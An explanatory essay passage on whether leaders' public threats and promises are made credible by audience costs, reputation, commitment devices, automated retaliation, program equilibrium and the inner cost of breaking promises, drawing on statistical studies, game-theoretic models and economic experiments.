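Counting every lack of resistance as a successful threat can distort comparisons between democracies and dictatorships. In an invented example, each group makes 20 real threats, of which 8 succeed, and is also involved in 80 minor incidents. The other side ignores 60 of the incidents involving democracies but only 40 of those involving dictatorships. Counting the ignored incidents as successes would credit democracies with 68 successes out of 100 and dictatorships with 48, although their threats worked equally well.

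Downes and Sechser therefore used a new collection of more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. (States make compellent threats to change what the other side is doing, and deterrent threats to keep it from starting.) They found no sign that democracies' threats were more effective. According to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, a 2017 study that corrected errors in the older dispute data also found that targets resisted democracies as often as they resisted other states. This also weakens Weeks's evidence about autocracies, since she measured credibility by resistance in the same dispute data.

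These results count against a democratic advantage, but less clearly against audience costs. If a politburo can punish its leader as effectively as voters can, comparing democracies with all other states will hide the effect of audience costs. McManus, whose work the same article summarises, found support for audience costs but argued that a threat's credibility also depends on military strength, the leader's security in office, and the hawkishness of the people who could block him.

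Researchers may also be including crises in which audience costs could not have helped. *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* (2016) argues that some wars have little to do with uncertainty about resolve. A state may attack a growing rival because it can't trust the rival to keep any bargain after becoming stronger, and a clearer threat wouldn't solve this. If audience costs raised the success rate of threats by 20 percentage points in half of all crises and had no effect in the rest, the average effect would be only 10 points, which a test using 200 threats could easily miss.

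Even a clear democratic advantage could have a cause other than audience costs. Schultz has argued that democratic threats succeed when the opposition party supports them, because the target then sees a united country. Nasser's reaction to the London rally fits this explanation well. Like Ramsay's account of open opposition, Schultz's explanation doesn't require voters to punish a leader for breaking his word.

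### Estimating costs that leaders never incurred

Researchers use structural models to infer the costs governments face in a crisis from the choices they make, much as a shopkeeper who sees a customer refuse a coat at £50 and buy it at £40 can infer roughly what it is worth to her. They write down a game, assume that governments play it sensibly, and calculate which costs would make the governments' actual choices most likely. They can then estimate the cost of backing down even for leaders who never did so.

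Kurizaki and Whang estimated audience costs in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, using data from 1919 to 1939. They found that the costs were higher in democracies and that targets were more likely to give way when the challenger's costs were larger. For very democratic states, the costs could be high enough to make war preferable to a concession. These findings are the strongest statistical support for Fearon's claim that audience costs can hold leaders to their public threats.

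Their estimates depend on the assumption that audience costs rise or fall in a straight line with a country's score on a standard scale of democracy. Two countries with the same score must have the same audience costs, so the model can't capture the differences Weeks expects between a politburo and a personalist dictatorship. In the model, only the state that started the crisis can incur audience costs.

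In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco dropped both assumptions and estimated a separate audience cost for each country, using monthly records of 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. In their model, each country chooses every month between peaceful behaviour, a crisis-level action such as a threat, and an attack. The more hostile of the two choices determines whether the pair begins the next month at peace, in crisis or at war. A country incurs an audience cost if it reduces its hostility while its opponent keeps up the dispute.

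All the estimates implied that countries suffer for backing down first. Democracies had higher audience costs on average, but the rank correlation between a country's costs and its democracy score was only 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Autocracies with legal provisions for removing the leader had higher costs than those without. Countries with a free press also had higher costs, as did countries that directly elected their leader. Democracies with long-standing foreign rivals, such as Israel and South Korea, had fairly moderate costs, perhaps because their voters give leaders more freedom to avoid a war.

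Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then used the fitted model to work out what would happen if one country's audience cost rose. They counted each pair of countries twice, once from each side.

| If a country's audience cost rises | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| It backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| It starts disputes more often | 81% |
| Its opponent starts disputes less often | 84% |
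| The two are at peace more of the time | 65% |

Higher audience costs make a country bolder, because it expects its opponent to give way. But they also discourage the opponent from starting disputes, and this effect usually matters more. Lebanon and Israel are one exception. If Lebanon's audience costs rose, both countries would start fewer disputes, but the disputes would last three or four months longer over the range studied, and the two countries would spend less time at peace.

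These figures are calculated from the model, so they depend on its assumptions. It treats each country's cost of backing down as the same against every opponent and constant throughout a dispute, although Fearon's costs grow. More importantly, it doesn't distinguish between the reasons a country might have for not backing down. If two countries exchange fire in May and only one continues in June, the model counts the other as having backed down, whether or not its leader ever made a public threat. A country might be reluctant to stop first because of angry voters, but also because of ambitious generals or fear that a neighbour will see weakness. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco deliberately leave the reason open. They have good evidence that backing down first is costly, but much less evidence that the cost is a punishment for breaking one's word.

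The dispute records are also an incident-by-incident version of the data that Downes and Sechser criticised. A sophisticated model can correct for leaders' choices about when to escalate, but it can't correct for the inclusion of incidents in which no one made a threat, such as clashes between fishing boats.

### A mechanism that leaves few traces

Gartzke and Lupu think much of this dispute results from testing for the wrong thing. Audience cost theory describes how public threats become credible, but most statistical tests look for an effect, such as whether democracies win more crises. Such tests can show that democracies do better without showing why.

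Gartzke and Lupu doubt that case studies can reveal audience costs at work, even though case studies should be better at revealing mechanisms. A leader who planned to trap himself with a public speech would have good reason not to write the plan down, since voters who learned of it might refuse to punish him for backing down. He might also know instinctively, without ever saying so, that he couldn't go back on his word. The absence of such plans from the archives is therefore weak evidence against audience costs.

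The reply works better against evidence about leaders, who may hide their intentions, than against evidence about voters, who have no reason to hide their anger. Snyder and Borghard looked at polls, parliamentary debates and newspapers as well as private papers, and an outcry over a broken threat should have appeared in those public sources. Gartzke and Lupu warn that a search of press reports will give biased results if the media fail to draw the public's attention to leaders' commitments. But they also point out that leaders can make little use of audience costs if the media don't inform the public.

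Shiping Tang's (2026) "quasi-metaanalysis" in the *European Journal of International Relations* applies Bayesian logic to the accumulated case studies. This means asking how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the theory were true than if it were false. Suppose the odds are even that audience costs commonly matter, and that historians would find a trace of them in 40 per cent of crises if they do and in 10 per cent if they don't. After four crises without a trace, the probability that audience costs commonly matter falls from 50 to about 16 per cent.

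If Gartzke and Lupu are right that the mechanism usually leaves no record, the first figure might be only 15 per cent, and the same four crises would reduce the probability only to 44 per cent. If we kept the original figures but counted Kennedy's regret over his September warning as a trace, one of the four crises would show a trace and the probability would be 54 per cent, slightly higher than where it began. Pooling cases still requires judgements about how often the mechanism leaves a trace and what counts as one, though it makes those judgements explicit.

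### Public and private threats

Audience cost theory implies that a threat should be more credible if voters hear it. Researchers can test this directly by comparing how governments react to their opponents' public and private statements.

In 2019, Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min used more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 to compare Soviet statements and actions with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Military and other material actions influenced the White House most. Private statements had more effect than public ones, apparently because the public ones contained so much noise.

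This is a problem for the theory, since sending the private messages carried no penalty. But the Soviet Union was an autocracy, and White House officials may have doubted that anyone in Moscow would punish Khrushchev for backing down. A similar study of how Soviet leaders interpreted American statements would be a better test of Fearon's hypothesis.

The Iranian hostage crisis also suggests that publicity was not decisive. Carter warned Iran, partly in private, of extremely grave consequences if it harmed the hostages or put them on trial, and he sent a large fleet to the region. Iran's leaders toned down their language and neither harmed the hostages nor tried them. In April 1980 Carter publicly threatened Iran again, this time demanding the hostages' release, and the threat failed. Snyder and Borghard conclude that what he demanded mattered more than whether he demanded it publicly. Iran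 could leave the hostages unharmed without giving anything up, whereas releasing them would have been a visible defeat.

Leaders also choose which messages to make public, which complicates any comparison of public and private commitments. Kennedy pledged publicly not to invade Cuba but promised secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey, because he didn't want allies to think he would trade away their protection. Both promises helped end the crisis. The secret promise had no domestic audience to enforce it, although the Soviet government could have embarrassed him by revealing it.

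Sawada and colleagues cite Makito Takei's 2024 study of public and private threats as part of the evidence consistent with audience costs. They find thinner evidence that these costs are usually large enough to bind a leader, and cite Katagiri and Min on that point. In terms of the condition c ≥ g, researchers have better reason to think that c is above zero than that it often reaches g.

### What each method can establish

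| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Following leaders after they back down | Whether those leaders suffered | How much leaders who avoided bluffing would have suffered |
| Case studies | What people complained about, and what an opponent noticed | How popular the leader would have been without the threat |
| Statistics on threats | Whether one kind of state's threats succeed more often | Whether fear of punishment is the reason |
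| Structural models | How large a cost would explain governments' choices, if the model is right | Whether the cost comes from an audience that minds a broken word |
| Comparing public and private messages | Which messages changed an opponent's assessment | Whether the sender was bound by them |

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a broken threat, but only in invented crises. The nearest historical equivalent would be a leader who threatened war against his voters' wishes, backed down without a good excuse, and lost support specifically for breaking his word. Finding such a case would show that this punishment happens outside surveys, but not how often the prospect of it keeps other leaders from bluffing.

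## Reputation as a cost that no one has to impose

A leader who breaks his word may lose credibility even if nobody decides to punish him. If he threatens war over the province and then stays at home, the neighbour may not believe his next threat, even if the neighbour isn't angry with him and has no wish to punish him. Historians who search for audience costs look instead for people who turned on a leader, such as voters or colleagues.

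### Sanctions and lost belief

People call both sanctions and losses of belief punishment, but they work differently. A sanction is a harm that someone decides to impose, like a vote against a prime minister. With a loss of belief, observers learn something from a breach and act on it for their own sake. Suppose a builder takes a customer's deposit and never turns up. The customer can sanction him by suing, which takes her time and money. Neighbours who hear the story and hire someone else are only protecting themselves.

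A loss of belief therefore requires much less of an audience than a sanction does. The neighbours don't have to disapprove of the builder or act together, because each of them is better off avoiding him whatever the others do. They also don't have to keep wanting to punish him, which was the hardest condition for voters to meet when a leader had been right to back down.

But observers still have to see the leader break his commitment, and he has to value his dealings with them. A builder who gets all his work from one large company loses no work when local homeowners stop trusting him.

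Direct sanctions for violating international law are rare, so the case for complying often rests on a vague estimate of reputational costs, according to Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*. Blandford argues that these costs extend beyond other states excluding an unreliable partner from later treaties, which is usually the only consequence scholars count. If exclusion were the only consequence, a state that thought its security was at stake would have little reason to obey the law.

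### What later dealings have to be worth

Game theorists describe this with a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other period after period. Let g again be the one-time gain from breaking a pledge, and let ℓ be what the leader loses in each later period because others no longer believe him. The weight he puts on the next period compared with the present one is δ, a number between 0 and 1. The next period's loss is then worth δℓ to him today, the one after that δ²ℓ, and so on. Adding these up, he keeps the pledge if

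δℓ/(1 − δ) ≥ g

This is the condition c ≥ g again, where c is now the value of the lost dealings. If g is 100 and ℓ is 10, a leader with a δ of 0.9 expects to lose 90 and breaks the pledge. With a δ of 0.95, he expects to lose 190 and keeps it. The threshold is a δ of about 0.91.

A leader may have a low δ because he is impatient or because he thinks the dealings may end. If he is perfectly patient but sees a 5 per cent chance each year that his partner will no longer need him, his δ is 0.95. If that chance rises to 10 per cent, his δ falls to 0.9 and the pledge fails, even though he is as patient as before.

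The formula also assumes that everyone hears of the breach and never forgets it. The table shows what happens if they don't.

| δ | What others do after the breach | Total loss | A pledge worth 100 to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | all stop believing him for good | 90 | breaks |
| 0.95 | all stop believing him for good | 190 | holds |
| 0.95 | all stop believing him for ten periods | 76 | breaks |
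| 0.95 | half never hear of it, the rest stop for good | 95 | breaks |

### How a small doubt keeps a reputation alive

Reputation seems to stop mattering if everyone knows when the dealings will end. The economist Reinhard Selten showed this with the example of a chain store that has shops in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open. The chain makes 2 in a town if the rival stays out, 0 if the two share the market and −1 if the chain starts a price war. The rival makes 0 if it stays out, ½ if the two share the market and −½ if there is a price war.

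In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten off, so it will share the market there, and the last rival will open. A price war in the nineteenth town can't change that, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to every town back to the first, so all twenty rivals open, even though it looks as if the chain should fight the first to frighten off the rest.

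Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption: rivals think there is a small chance that the chain prefers price wars to sharing a market. An ordinary chain, which prefers sharing, can now gain by fighting, because if it shares even once, later rivals will know it is ordinary and will all open stores.

Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is the unusual type is enough to keep rivals out while more than ten towns remain. A rival will open only if the chain is at least as likely to share the market as to fight, so each price war at least doubles later rivals' estimate of the chance that the chain is the unusual type. After nine doublings, one in a thousand becomes more than a half, and no further rival will take the risk. So only a few rivals, those near the end, can ever find it worthwhile to test the chain.

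If rivals initially put the chance that the chain is the unusual type at one in ten, the first seventeen stay out and the eighteenth opens a store. An ordinary chain then fights with a probability of one third. If the chain fights, the next rival raises that estimate to one in four and may stay out. In the last town, an ordinary chain always gives in.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, similarly concluded that a money-losing price war in one town can be rational because the reputation it creates deters rivals elsewhere. Milgrom also pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that the effect can survive even if every rival knows the chain is ordinary, so long as none of them is sure that the others know it.

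An ordinary chain must still care enough about later towns to fight the first rival. In this example, Kreps and Wilson's results imply that it gives in if it weights payoffs in the next town at less than a third of those in the present one. The repeated-game condition gives the same threshold when a price war costs 1 and giving in loses the chain 2 in each later town.

The same reasoning applies to promises. If partners think there is a small chance that a leader always keeps his word, a less scrupulous leader has reason to do the same until near the end of their dealings. Partners therefore learn little about him from his early record. Both types of chain would have fought in the first seventeen towns, so the last three rivals know no more about the chain than the first one did. A long record of kept promises may likewise mean only that breaking them was not yet worthwhile.

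### Honesty in diplomacy

Anne Sartori applied the idea to diplomacy in *The Might of the Pen* (2003), which models diplomatic statements as cheap talk between states that meet repeatedly in different situations. A state caught bluffing is less able to communicate, and less likely to get what it wants, in the near future, so it has a reason to be honest even if no voter is listening. If it admits that it cares little about one dispute, others may believe it when it says it cares about the next.

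The earlier formula for bluffing shows how strong this reason is. A leader who can't fight at all, and who values being believed at 190, should bluff for a prize of 100 only if the rival is more than about 66 per cent likely to yield. If others would forget the bluff after ten periods, he would lose only 76, and the threshold would fall to about 43 per cent.

A reputation for honesty is different from a reputation for resolve. If the leader says at the start that he won't fight for the province and then lets it go, others learn that he is unwilling to fight, but also that he tells the truth. If he threatens war first and then lets it go, he also damages his reputation for honesty, and only that damage comes from breaking his word.

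Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, also argue that leaders keep their word so that others will believe them in later crises. They compare what happens when the whole country shares a reputation for honesty with what happens when each leader has his own. If each leader has his own, citizens have the incentive Weeks described to replace a leader who is caught bluffing. Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy should work better when leaders are accountable at home.

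*The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* applies similar reasoning to agreements. In its model, foreign governments refuse to cooperate with a leader who cheated until he leaves office, and citizens remove him if that costs them less than the lost cooperation. If the cooperation is worth 190, for example, citizens will replace him at a cost of 50 but not if it takes a civil war costing 500. Leaders who are easy to replace can therefore make deeper commitments.

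The foreign governments in this model may have to turn down agreements that would benefit them. This is easy if they distrust the leader. But if they expect him to keep an agreement but refuse it to make an example of him, they are imposing a sanction, and they must be willing to keep imposing it.

### Whether governments learn from past conduct

Scholars disagree about whether governments draw these lessons. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics*, studied a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. Drawing on social psychology, he argued that observers attribute an adversary's decision to stand firm to its character, but a decision to give way to its circumstances. A state can therefore acquire a reputation for toughness among its adversaries, but not for weakness.

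Mercer argues that people explain unwelcome behaviour by character. A broken promise of restraint is unwelcome to those it was meant to protect, so his argument implies that they will hold it against whoever made it, even if an adversary would have excused the same person for an empty threat.

Daryl Press studied crises from the 1930s and the Cold War and reached a similar conclusion about threats. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American officials based their predictions of what opponents would do on how often those opponents had backed down before. Power and interests explained their judgements better.

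Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, think both men looked for the effects of reputation in the wrong places. If a state backs down, others may conclude that it cares little about the issue. An official who later says that the state has no interest in fighting is relying on its past conduct, even if he doesn't mention that conduct. Once a crisis has begun, leaders concentrate on new information, such as troop movements, so past conduct should matter most earlier, when a government is deciding whether to start a dispute.

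Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought that since Suez Britain had always preferred to make a deal over its colonies, most recently in Rhodesia. The junta concluded that Britain wouldn't fight for the islands. But Argentine leaders discussed this record before the invasion, so a historian who examined only the crisis that followed would miss it. (The junta was wrong, since Britain sent a task force and retook the islands. A reputation can influence a decision without being a good guide.)

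Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the idea on records of military disputes from 1816 to 2001. They counted a state as having damaged its reputation if it yielded without using force, and assumed the damage faded over ten years.

| Comparison | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not in ten years | more than twice as high |
| The same, but counting only challengers who were not involved in the earlier dispute | about 60% higher |
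| Yielded over territory last year, compared with not in ten years (new territorial challenges only) | more than 15 times as high |
| Won no war or other armed dispute in ten years, compared with winning one last year | 50% higher |

The second row matters most for the idea of lost belief, because it suggests that bystanders learn from what they see. Those lessons don't carry over to every kind of dispute, though. Yielding in a dispute about something other than territory had a much smaller effect on new territorial challenges, and that effect could have been due to chance.

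States that yield may also be weak or uninterested in ways that challengers can see without looking at their past behaviour. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for military capabilities, alliances and how many disputes a state had been in. The effect also remained when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. This makes it harder to attribute the whole result to lasting differences between countries, but a state's interests can change. They also used the kind of dispute records that Downes and Sechser criticised for including incidents in which nobody made a demand.

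A larger problem for audience cost theory is that the test measures whether a state gave way, not whether it broke its word. A state that gave way quietly counts the same as one that had first threatened war. The finding therefore suggests that giving way is less attractive than it looks, which lowers g, but it doesn't show that a threat adds anything to c.

The effect may also be too small to decide a serious crisis. Suppose a state normally has a 5 per cent chance each year of facing a challenge in which it would lose 100. If yielding doubles that chance, the state's expected loss rises by 5 in the first year. If the effect then fades evenly over ten years, the total added loss is 27.5, so the leader who could save 80 by not fighting for his province would still give way.

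Evidence about alliances bears more directly on broken promises. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that other states seek out countries that keep their alliance commitments and give them better terms. The critic they were answering, also on War on the Rocks, agreed that past behaviour probably influences how adversaries see the United States, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The two sides disagree mainly about how far a lesson from one dispute carries over to another.

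### Excuses, last rounds and new leaders

A good excuse can prevent a loss of trust just as it can prevent disapproval. Suppose partners think there is an 80 per cent chance that a leader is trustworthy. Trustworthy leaders break one pledge in ten, when an emergency forces them to, and untrustworthy leaders break half of theirs. After a breach, partners should lower their estimate to 44 per cent. But if they are convinced that any leader would have broken the pledge in the emergency he faced, they have learned nothing about him, and their estimate should stay at 80 per cent.

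Even without an excuse, conduct is often hard to interpret. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out stalemates and compromises when measuring reputation because observers could read them either way. Egypt lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 on the battlefield but showed it was willing to fight a stronger enemy. The same ambiguity protects the reputation of a leader who only partly keeps a promise.

Leaders face a last-round problem even when their countries have no last round, because leaders leave office. If being believed is worth 10 a year to a country and the discount factor δ is 0.95, the country loses 190 by breaking a pledge. A leader with two years left in office bears less than 19 of that loss. Unless he cares what happens to his successors, he will break some pledges that his country would be better off keeping.

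Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no sign in their data that a change of leader erases a state's record, though it does in one of Guisinger and Smith's two worlds. States whose leader had yielded and then left office faced about as many new challenges as those whose leader had yielded and stayed. If a reputation for honesty works the same way as one for resolve, voters can't restore their country's credibility simply by replacing the leader who damaged it.

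But a successor who inherits the distrust may not intend to keep the promise. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the next election will bring in someone who doesn't care about the promise, a foreign government can't be more than 70 per cent sure that it will outlast the election, however honest the present leader is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this the type shift problem. It adds that intentions can also change without an election, because gaining power may change people.

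### A prize larger than any reputation

Patell and Guest consider a case where the gain from breaking a promise might be enormous. Suppose the United States were about to develop AI so powerful that it could get its way against every rival and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible, but a rival might attack first if it feared this outcome. To prevent such a war, the United States could promise never to use its advantage to threaten another country's survival.

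In the model, the United States may be restrained or aggressive, and its rivals don't know which. Both types make the promise because both want to avoid being attacked, so rivals can't infer American intentions from it. The promise can reassure them only by binding an aggressive United States, and it does that only if breaking it would cost at least as much as dominance is worth.

Ordinary reputations are unlikely to be worth that much. If ℓ is still 10 but g rises from 100 to 10,000, the promise holds only if δ is at least 0.999. The prize would also shrink ℓ, because a country that dominates all the others needs their trust less. If it no longer needed their trust at all, ℓ would be zero and no amount of patience would make the promise hold. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

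They don't expect American voters to make the promise credible, since voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. However, they cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. They think breaking the promise would still have some cost, because the United States might prefer being a prosperous country that others admire to being a tyrant that they fear. But they consider this cost probably too small to make the promise credible by itself.

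Spending money to show good intentions works no better in this case. A resolved leader can outspend an unresolved one on a parade because he cares more about the province. But an aggressive United States would gain more from avoiding an early war than a restrained United States would, because it also gets the chance to dominate. So it would match anything a restrained United States was willing to spend.

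A promise that doesn't bind may still be enough to prevent an attack if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival would lose 1,000 if it were dominated and 200 if it attacked first. It should attack only if it puts the chance of domination above 20 per cent. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that an advantage allowing domination is possible, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then use it. The overall chance of domination is 24 per cent, so the rival should attack. If a promise lowered the chance of use to 45 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 18 per cent and the rival would hold back. The promise can have this effect only if the rival thinks that at least some American governments would keep it when they could gain by breaking it.

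## Commitments that hold without anyone to punish a breach

A leader who loses other people's trust by breaking his word suffers even if nobody sets out to punish him, but the loss still depends on how they react. Perhaps every binding pledge depends on other people in this way. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. A pledge binds its maker only if breaking it would be worse for him than keeping it when the temptation comes.
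2. Words alone do not change which of the two is worse.
3. Only other people's reactions can change that.

In terms of the condition c ≥ g, the words of a pledge leave c at zero, and only other people can raise it.

Thomas Hobbes is the classic source for the view that agreements need enforcement. He wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", meaning that people who make an agreement have no security unless some power can force them to keep it. He allowed that a few people keep their word out of pride in not needing to break it, but considered them too rare to rely on, especially among those who pursue wealth or command.

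David Hume's account of promising, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), needs no sovereign. Two farmers have corn that ripens on different days, and each could use the other's help with the harvest. The one who gets help first has no reason to return it, the other foresees this, and both lose their crops. Hume saw promising as a convention that solves this problem. Someone who says "I promise" accepts that nobody will trust him again if he fails, so he has an interest in keeping his word. Hume thought people come to feel that breaking a promise is wrong only after the convention exists.

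### Removing the option

Physical circumstances can prevent a breach even when no one would punish it. An army that has burned the bridge behind it can't retreat across the river, even if no soldier would face a court martial for retreating.

An army can often rebuild a bridge it has burned, so removing an option usually amounts to creating a large c, the cost of breaking the commitment, without anyone having to impose it. If a general would gain 80 by retreating but lose 90 by rebuilding the bridge under fire, he stays. Similarly, a government that renounces a weapon by destroying its stock will rebuild the stock if having the weapon again would be worth 40 to it and a new stock would cost 30.

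Schelling's illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. The other driver needs to see him do it, because otherwise he has bound himself without being believed.

The Soviet Union came close to making nuclear retaliation automatic. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how its "Dead Hand" system worked once someone had turned it on. Sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they found one and the link to the Soviet leadership was dead, the system passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, who could still choose whether to use it.

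Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a fully automatic threat would be more convincing. In 2023 they asked 800 people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO sent missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Some read that President Putin would make the final decision, others that a computer would. Those who read about the computer put the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 points higher, and 20 per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of those who read that Putin would decide.

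The effect was weaker among politicians. When Schwartz and Horowitz gave 117 members of Parliament a toned-down version in 2024, the MPs thought an attack about equally likely whether or not the threat was automatic, at just under 40 per cent. They were still 9 points less likely to support defying the automatic threat. Perhaps they were less sure of their estimates when they couldn't reason with the decision-maker, or thought an automatic system would give them a better excuse for backing down.

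The respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real rival might not know this, and would have good reason to wonder whether the leader had kept a way to switch the system off. If so, the leader faces the same choice as before.

A system that can't be switched off could also start a war over a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm and did not report it. An automatic system would have had nobody to make that judgment. Suppose a machine would certainly deter the neighbour from seizing a province worth 40. If a false alarm would start a war with losses of 100, the machine is worth having so long as the chance of a false alarm is below 40 per cent. If the losses would be 100,000, the chance has to be below 0.04 per cent.

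### Handing over the decision

A leader can also give the decision to someone who would want to carry out the threat. The leader who valued the province at 40 would not fight for it, but a general who valued it at 300 would. If the general has the final say, the threat is credible even if no one would punish backing down.

The economist Kenneth Rogoff applied this idea to promises in 1985. He argued that a government that can't credibly promise low inflation should hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Bennett McCallum objected that this only relocates the problem, because the government can take the power back.

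McCallum's objection applies to the general too. Often a law, or colleagues who would object, stops a leader from dismissing him, and then the commitment still needs an audience. But a breach is easier for that audience to detect. Voters can hardly miss the sacking of a central banker, whereas they may struggle to tell whether a government has kept a promise about inflation.

### Programs that read one another

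The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a stranger way to make commitments hold without punishment in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player writes a computer program to play for him, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses.

In Susan and Roberto's joint project, each gets 7 if both work and 6 if both slack, but each gets more by slacking, whatever the other does. Suppose both submit the same program, which chooses to work if the other player's program is identical to it and to slack otherwise. Then both programs choose to work, and each player gets 7. If Susan submits any other program, Roberto's will choose to slack, and she can get at most 6.

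Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least what he could guarantee himself, even if the players meet only once. Roberto's program arguably punishes Susan for submitting a different one, but he settled his response in advance and can't change it. He therefore doesn't have to notice a breach and then decide whether to retaliate, which was the difficulty for voters whose leader had sensibly backed down.

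The rule that a program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is fragile, because an extra comma in one program would stop both from cooperating. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will. More basically, each player must be sure that the program he has read is the one that will run, and nobody can read a politician's or a company's intentions in this way.

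### The inner cost of breaking a promise

People often feel bad about breaking a promise. If the feeling is strong enough, it can deter them as punishment would, so making a promise can change what they do even when nobody can punish a breach.

To measure this, researchers have to remove every outside reason for keeping a promise. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, did so with a game that strangers played once. Player A could end the game at once, giving each of them $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave A $12 unless it came up 1. Rolling therefore cost B $4, which is the value of g in this game.

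The experimenters paired the players by number, so B had no reputation to protect and no later dealings with A to lose. An A who got nothing also couldn't tell whether B had refused to roll or had rolled a 1. The ℓ in the repeated-game condition was therefore zero, and a selfish B should have kept the $14 whatever he had said.

Without messages, 44 per cent of Bs chose to roll, compared with 67 per cent when each B could first send A a written message. In a version where A could secure $7 for each of them by ending the game, messages raised the share from 25 to 49 per cent. Of the Bs who promised to roll, 79 per cent did, as did 33 per cent of those who sent another message or none. Trustworthy people may have been more likely to promise, so the rise of 22 to 24 points when messages were allowed is a better guide to the effect of messages than the 46-point gap between Bs who promised and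 those who didn't.

### Keeping one's word or meeting expectations

Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the effect to guilt about letting people down. Let τ be the probability that B thinks A attaches to his rolling, and γ be how sensitive B is to guilt. Rolling gives A $10 on average, so B thinks that A expects 10τ, and refusing to roll costs B a guilt of 10γτ. He rolls if

10γτ > 4

If B's γ is 0.6 and he thinks A puts the chance of his rolling at one half, his guilt from not rolling would be 3, and he keeps the money. If a promise raises that chance to three quarters, his guilt would be 4.5, and he rolls. In this account, a promise works by raising the other person's expectations.

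Their evidence was that Bs who rolled thought As had more strongly expected them to roll. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, pointed out that the decision to roll could instead cause the belief, because people who intend to roll may assume that others can guess it. He therefore designed an experiment to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the expectation.

His 192 participants in Jena exchanged messages in pairs, and most promised to roll if they got the choice. Then one member of each pair got the choice, and in half of the pairs the other member was replaced by someone from another pair. Only the person choosing knew about the swap, and that person could read what the new partner had been promised before it. The new partner's hopes were therefore about as high as the old one's, but they came from someone else's promise.

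Among people who had promised to roll, 73 per cent did so for the partner they had made the promise to. Only 54 per cent did so for a new partner who had received the same promise from someone else. Their beliefs about what the partner expected were nearly the same in both cases. Vanberg concluded that people value keeping their own word, apart from any wish to meet expectations.

In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) changed the other person's expectations without changing the promise, and found that promisers behaved more generously when those expectations were higher. In *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) then varied promises and expectations in the same experiment by telling participants that they were either likely or unlikely to switch partners.

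| What partners expected | Kept own promise | Kept someone else's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Less, because an exchange was likely | 58% | 28% |
| More, because an exchange was unlikely | 51% | 47% |

People were twice as likely to keep their own promise as someone else's when expectations were low, but the difference could have been due to chance when expectations were high. They were no more likely to keep their own promises when the partner expected more of them. These results favour Vanberg's explanation, although Dufwenberg had helped to propose the rival one. However, they do so only in the low-expectation condition. Even in the group that kept promises most often, 42 per cent broke them.

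The dispute matters because guilt requires somebody to disappoint. If people keep promises only to meet expectations, they have little reason to keep one that nobody believes. They would still need an audience, though not one that could punish them. But if they care about keeping their word for its own sake, they may keep a promise even when nobody believes it.

### Whether anyone is watching

The experimenters could still see who broke a promise, and participants may have cared what they thought. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the first experiment in which the experimenters could not see who broke a promise, and reports results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

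Other evidence suggests being seen does matter. In *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (2025), participants promised to try to choose £6 for each player rather than £10 for themselves and nothing for the other. In one version, a computer sometimes made the choice instead, so a selfish result might not have been the participant's doing. This excuse raised the share who broke their promises from 24 to 51 per cent. The other 49 per cent kept their word even though they could have hidden a breach. Among participants who had the same excuse but had never communicated, only 19 per cent chose to share.

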